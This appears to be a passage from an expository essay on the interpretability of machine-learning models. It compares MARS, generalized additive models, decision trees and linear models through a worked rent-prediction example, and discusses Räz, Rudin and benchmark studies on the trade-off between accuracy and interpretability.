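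The data can also help to set the penalty c. Wang and colleagues fit MARS to simulated noise, measure df, and choose c so that the formula for C equals the measured df. If a model with nine terms had a df of 29, c would be 2 × (29 − 9)/(9 − 1) = 5. In their simulations with 200 observations, the corrected penalty gave better predictions than the default, especially when there were many inputs. Choosing c by actual cross-validation did slightly better still.

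So GCV is weak evidence that MARS contains two kinds of simplicity. The way people read the model is better evidence. To understand the rent formula, a reader first uses the knots to divide the flats into groups, as she would with a tree: flats up to 60 m², larger flats within 5 km, and larger flats further out. She then works out what an extra square metre or kilometre does in each group, as she would with a linear model. As Räz says, both ways of reading still work for MARS, but she needs to use them together.

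### Generalized additive models

Hastie and Tibshirani developed generalized additive models, or GAMs, in the 1980s. A GAM replaces each weighted input of a linear model with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The curves are usually smooth and can have almost any shape, though a modeller may make some straight lines. The word "generalized" refers to an optional transformation of the sum, which Räz leaves aside and the rent model doesn't need.

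The curves are usually fitted by backfitting, which adjusts one curve at a time while holding the others fixed. The office sets α to the average rent, say 1,400 euros, and starts with both curves at zero. One flat in the data has 80 m² at 10 km and a rent of 1,470 euros. The algorithm first subtracts the average from every rent, which leaves 70 euros for this flat, and draws a smooth curve through these remainders against area. In this example, the curve's value at 80 m² is +120 euros. This understates the effect of area, because large flats in the data tend to lie far out, where rents are lower.

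To fit the distance curve, the algorithm subtracts both the average and the new area curve, leaving 1,470 − 1,400 − 120 = −50 euros for the flat, and draws a curve through these remainders against distance. If its value at 10 km is −80, the flat's remainder in the second round for area is 1,470 − 1,400 + 80 = 150 euros. The remainders of other distant flats rise in the same way, and so does the area curve. The algorithm keeps alternating until the curves barely change. It also centres each curve so that its average over the training flats is zero. Otherwise it could add 100 euros to one curve and subtract 100 from the other without changing any prediction. Readers can therefore learn how much the predicted rent changes from the difference between two points on a curve, but little from the height of a single point.

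Suppose the finished curves have the values in brackets below. The other cells give the predicted rents in euros:

| Distance | 40 m² (−350) | 60 m² (−50) | 80 m² (+150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km (+250) | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 km (0) | 1,050 | 1,350 | 1,550 |
| 10 km (−100) | 950 | 1,250 | 1,450 |

Going from 40 to 60 m² adds 300 euros and going from 60 to 80 m² adds 200, so the effect of extra area depends on the starting area, unlike in a linear model. But each of these increases is the same across rows, so a tenant can use the area curve alone to see what 20 more square metres would cost her, wherever she lives.

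For the same reason, a set of simple plots can show the whole function. According to the teaching notes *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods*, this works for any number of inputs. A GAM with ten inputs needs ten plots, whereas ten inputs that all interact would need a surface nobody can draw. A GAM is also easy to explore from a few examples, though less so than a linear model. An analyst who knows the model is additive can try ten areas at 5 km and ten distances at 60 m², a total of 19 different queries, and work out the rents for all 100 combinations. But she can't extend the curves beyond the values she tried, whereas she could extend a straight line.

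### First the form, then the parts

Räz sees MARS and GAMs as generalizations in different directions. GAMs have no interactions but can use nearly any curve, while MARS models can include some interactions but use only bent lines. He considers the parts of a MARS model easier to interpret because a reader can understand bent lines from their formulas as well as from plots. This is plainly true of a line with one bend at 60 m², but a line with twelve bends would be no easier to describe than a smooth curve, and most readers would plot both.

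The two families also overlap. If the office bans interactions in MARS, it gets an additive model whose curves are bent lines, and can read it just like a GAM. So the modeller has to choose between flexible curves and interactions only when she wants more flexible curves than MARS allows or more interactions than a GAM allows.

Räz also says that a MARS decomposition tells us more about the data than a GAM's does. In a GAM, the effect of area is the same at every distance because the modeller imposed this from the start, whether or not the market works that way. A GAM fits a curve to every input, including useless ones, unless somebody removes them or uses a version that selects inputs automatically. MARS searches for the inputs and interactions that improve its predictions, so Räz says that its decomposition contains only the important ones.

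However, Milborrow warns that when two inputs are closely related, the algorithm picks one of them somewhat arbitrarily, and the chosen one then looks more important than it is. If the office also recorded the number of rooms, MARS might use area and leave out rooms, or do the reverse. An input that f doesn't use may therefore still be relevant to rents.

Räz finds that people come to understand MARS and generalized additive models in the same two steps. First they grasp the function's form, meaning what parts it has and which inputs each part uses. Then they inspect the parts, often by plotting them. He sees people understanding trees in the same order.

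The rent models show why one has to know a model's form before using its plots. The GAM and the MARS model each have an area part that one can plot as a single line, and a tenant could read the difference in rent between 60 and 80 m² off either plot. The GAM's difference of 200 euros holds across the whole city, but the MARS model's difference of 300 euros holds only within 5 km of the centre. She could not tell from the plots alone where each answer holds.

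## How to compare models, and when to prefer an interpretable one

### Four dimensions

MARS models are easier to read than generalized additive models in one respect and harder in another. Räz draws on such cases to identify four dimensions along which interpretability varies. A model becomes harder to understand as it takes more inputs, as it grows in size, as the effect of a single input departs further from a straight line, and as its inputs interact in more complicated ways. The four rent models compare as follows:

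| Model | Inputs | Size | Effect of a single input | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 weights and a constant | Straight line | None |
| Tree | 2 | 3 questions, 4 regions | Steps | Area with distance |
| MARS | 2 | 4 terms, 2 knots | Bent line | Area with distance |
| GAM | 2 | 2 curves and a constant | Smooth curve of almost any shape | None |

The linear model ranks first or ties for first in every column, so we can place it above the others without weighing one column against another. We can't rank the other three this way. For example, the GAM does better than the MARS model on interactions but worse on the effect of a single input. The linear model would lose its clear lead if it had twelve inputs and the tree still had three questions.

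Räz argues that models can't be ranked by their interactions alone. People can plot the joint effect of two inputs as a surface but not the joint effect of three, yet even fairly small trees can have interactions among more than two inputs and still be readable. Suppose the office added just one question to its tree, used only for large flats within 5 km, about whether the flat is above the third floor. The effect of the floor would then depend on both area and distance. A product of three bent lines in a MARS model also makes three inputs interact, but it is much harder to grasp.

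Räz's explanation is that a tree's interactions are of a very simple kind, a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. This is plausible, but it means his fourth dimension, the "degree and complexity" of interactions, contains two scales. Degree is easy to count, but he offers no measure of complexity.

Interpretability has no single degree, so it can't have a single threshold. In practice, researchers set limits within one family of models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods and allowed their decision trees at most six questions on any path, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. This limit is a convention, since a tree that reaches it can still have 64 regions. They compared trees with each other by counting nodes, and linear models by counting non-zero weights, but declined to compare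 interpretability across families. They call it counter-intuitive that decision trees ranked low on interpretability under the criteria of an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues.

### Two formal measures

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, suggest that interpretability is analogous to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but almost certainly no short program can produce the results of a million coin tosses. By this standard, the linear rent model is interpretable because one line specifies it. Gambhir and colleagues rank common models on one axis, from proprietary systems up to simple formulas with a few adjustable numbers, but they don't calculate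 any description lengths and they call the ranking subjective.

Description length matters for understanding, because nobody can hold in mind a function that takes a whole book to write down. But a short description isn't enough. Gambhir and colleagues themselves compare deep networks to pseudo-random number generators, whose output a person could work out in principle but not in practice. Such a generator may be only a few lines of code, yet nobody can foresee its output without calculating, so people hardly grasp it in Räz's sense.

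Description length also doesn't reflect how a model is written down. The office's tree is easier to grasp with distance as its first question than with area, but both versions compute the same function and so have the same shortest program. The length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long program. But the rent models are so short that whether the tree or the linear model has the shorter program might depend on whether the language has a built-in command for trees or for weighted sums.

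Computational complexity gives a more exact measure. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, 2025) count a model as interpretable if a computer can efficiently generate explanations of its decisions, which they distinguish from human understanding. They mainly study models that make yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no inputs, and consider five questions about a single decision. In the table, "easy" means the time a computer needs grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means no method is efficient in every case, assuming some widely held conjectures are true.

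| Question about one decision | Single tree | Single linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy |
| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy |
| How few inputs are enough to guarantee it? | Hard | Easy |
| If these inputs stay fixed, how often does the decision stay the same? | Easy | Hard |
| How much did each input contribute (its Shapley value)? | Easy | Hard |

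Which model is more interpretable in this sense depends on the question someone wants to answer. This supports Räz's view that no single scale covers both models, though they no longer differ on the last two questions if the linear model's weights are small whole numbers.

Trees and linear models also behave differently in ensembles, where several models vote on each decision. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five questions remain easy. Three trees with ten regions each divide the inputs into at most 1,000 combined regions, and a computer can check them all. But two linear models are enough to make even the first two questions hard. Roughly, one model can test whether a sum is at least some target, and the other whether it is at most the target. Both tests pass only if the sum equals the target, and determining whether any choice of inputs achieves this is a well-known hard problem.

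These results are a poor guide to what people can grasp. A computer can easily answer four of the questions for a single tree of any size, even one too large for anybody to grasp. Because the questions concern single decisions, a person may get every answer from the computer without understanding the function as a whole. The problem with two linear models also comes from the voting. If the office averaged its linear model with a second one, say 540 + 18 × area − 52 × distance, it would get 520 + 19 × area − 51 × distance, which is as easy to grasp as either.

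### Is interpretability ill-defined?

Even if no single measure works, Räz does not accept Lipton's view that interpretability is ill-defined or Krishnan's view that it is not a goal worth pursuing in itself. He compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Mathematicians need different methods to prove different propositions, but the criteria for an acceptable proof are clear, and checking a given proof is comparatively easy. Similarly, people come to understand a tree and a GAM in different ways, but in each case we can say clearly what they understand.

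The analogy holds only in part. Mathematicians require each step of a proof to follow from what came before, whatever method the proof uses. If interpretability is like this, it also needs a standard that applies to every model. Räz's two criteria for grasping, what-if inferences and foresight without calculation, could provide one, since we can apply them to any model. But then interpretability has a common core, and only the ways of achieving it differ. This is a weaker thesis than the claim that interpretability itself is heterogeneous, and his four cases support it better.

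Grasping also comes in degrees and varies between readers, unlike the validity of a proof. It is more like how easy a proof is to follow, for which mathematicians have no clear criteria.

Räz disagrees with Lipton only slightly. He says his findings strengthen Lipton's point that interpretability is not one thing, and denies only that this makes it ill-defined. His reply to Krishnan is less complete. Even if engineers know exactly what it means to understand each model, it doesn't follow that they should want this for its own sake, and one of Räz's own reasons for caring about interpretability is that people need to know predictions to challenge them. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote 2023) associates Krishnan with the pragmatist view that opacity is a problem when it gets in the way of some purpose. Räz's argument about heterogeneity doesn't give pragmatists a reason to abandon this view.

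### When to prefer an interpretable model

In 2019, Rudin argued for replacing black boxes with interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. As Räz presents her argument, explanations of a black box only approximate it, so they are necessarily wrong to some extent. An interpretable model doesn't need such an explanation, and Rudin holds that in many cases it is as accurate as a black box.

Räz agrees that a global grasp of a model is better than local explanations of a black box if other things, including accuracy, are equal. In his later chapter, he reasons that someone who knows the whole function can work out how any change in the inputs would alter a prediction, which makes separate explanations of single predictions superfluous. But he also worries about lost accuracy, because a less accurate model is further from the truth about the world, just as an approximate explanation is further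 from the truth about the model. He cites a 2021 study by Chang and colleagues as grounds to expect similar accuracy from both kinds of model on tabular data, such as the office's records of areas and distances. If we accept such results, he says, we should prefer the interpretable models.

The chapter also suggests that local explanations can direct attention away from the choice of model. A tenant might learn that f would have returned 100 euros less if her flat were slightly smaller. This doesn't explain why the office uses f at all, which she may want to know. Räz thinks that if a black box predicts no better than a model she could understand, this alone may be enough to challenge its decisions.

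Engineers can also train a small tree or list of rules to imitate the black box. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that such imitations help laypeople more than local explanations, which can change drastically after a trivial change in the input. He adds that only user studies can show how large a tree can get before it stops helping. But a tenant who understands the imitation will make false inferences about the black box wherever the two differ. If the small tree is accurate enough to replace the black box, the office could use the tree instead.

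Interpretability also matters less for some tasks. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of physicists who train a network as a fast substitute for a simulation they already understand.

### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why she expects simple models to do well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also thought that accurate models generally have to be complex, but Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this claim.

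Her argument starts from noise, as when two identical flats have different rents. Noise makes complex models generalize worse, so users turn to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share perform about equally well. A large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. For example, if every function close to a good polynomial of degree five is also good, one of them may be a polynomial of degree three.

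Rudin also reports cases from practice. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Power engineers could comment on the simpler models, which helped the team find problems in the data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, found that an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

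The theoretical argument works only if simple functions can approximate the complex ones well enough. A simpler function can also still be hard to understand. For example, a polynomial of degree three with 30 inputs can have 5,456 terms. Rudin restricts her claim to noisy problems. Complex neural networks dominate in image recognition and language, where she says there is little noise.

Billa and colleagues recently compared the accuracy of interpretable models on 216 real tabular datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes such as rents and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They trained the models on half of each dataset, used a quarter to adjust settings and tested on the remaining quarter, repeating this with four different divisions.

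For numerical outcomes, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, a type of GAM that can also include interactions, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The difference between these two was not statistically significant in a direct comparison. Decision trees did worse, and linear models were among the least accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machines did slightly better, but most methods performed too similarly to rank clearly.

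Billa and colleagues tested no black-box models, so their study doesn't measure how much accuracy an engineer gives up by avoiding them. They cite Kruschel and colleagues' study, which focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but don't test it themselves. Their own results show that the choice among interpretable models can matter a great deal, at least when the outcome is a number.

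Räz's dimensions are useful here because "use an interpretable model" is too vague an instruction. Rudin considers linear models too simple for many problems and recommends GAMs with few inputs, or trees optimized as a whole. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin replies that he was grading CART, which doesn't optimize the tree as a whole. People can read an optimized tree the same way as a CART tree, so a more accurate tree of the same size need not be harder to understand.

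With GAMs, however, higher accuracy may come from interactions. In an earlier study, another additive method outperformed explainable boosting machines, and Billa and colleagues say this was because the researchers ran the boosting machines without interactions. An office that wants tenants to read the effect of area from a single curve should therefore ask for a GAM without interactions and check how much less accurate it is.

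The office also has to decide where accuracy matters. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear model can predict better than a flexible one in a new setting even if it did worse in the original one. Suppose that rents in one city deviate from the best linear model by 100 euros, up for some flats and down for others, and a flexible model learns this pattern. In a second city, the pattern is the same but the deviations are only 40 euros. The flexible model is now off by 60 euros and the linear model by 40. If the deviations in the second city were 60 euros, the flexible model would do better.

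In this simple case, the linear model predicts better if less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over. The proof assumes that both cities have the same mix of flats and the same linear part. If the price per square metre changes, the linear model's predictions will also be wrong. So to check whether the models meet Räz's requirement of equal accuracy, the office should compare them on flats from the years and places where it will use them.

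### Medicine and deep networks

Grote doubts that simple models are enough for medicine. He distinguishes "strong" interpretability by design, which relies on simple models, from a "moderate" kind, which typically combines deep learning with parts that people can interpret. He thinks the strong kind may not be feasible but is more optimistic about the moderate kind. His example is a neural network by Barnett and colleagues that analyzes mammograms with a method modeled on how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

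Grote's doubts are most convincing for medical images, where the inputs are thousands of pixels and a small tree has little chance of finding a tumour. But opacity is also dangerous there. He cites a study by DeGrave and colleagues in which many networks for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on features such as text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a network may fail in a hospital that takes its X-rays differently. There is less reason to doubt simple models for tabular records. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies in which machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression.

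Räz places deep networks at the low end of all four dimensions. They usually have many inputs and parameters, they are highly nonlinear, and they capture interactions among many inputs. Making a network smaller would therefore remove only one obstacle. He expects people to need several methods in combination, as they do with MARS, but he doesn't think the methods for MARS, GAMs or trees will transfer straightforwardly to networks. Many local explanations approximate a network with a linear model near one input, but Räz argues that understanding networks will require moving beyond the linear paradigm.

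This low rating depends partly on what engineers use networks for. If the office trained a deep network on area and distance alone, it could plot the predicted rents as a surface. As long as the surface was reasonably smooth, a tenant could see roughly what any flat would cost, even if the network had a million parameters. The size of the model hardly matters for functional interpretability when there are so few inputs. Nobody can draw such a plot for a network that takes thousands of pixels as input. Grote's moderate approach may help doctors understand parts of a network, but they may still be unable to foresee what the whole network will predict.
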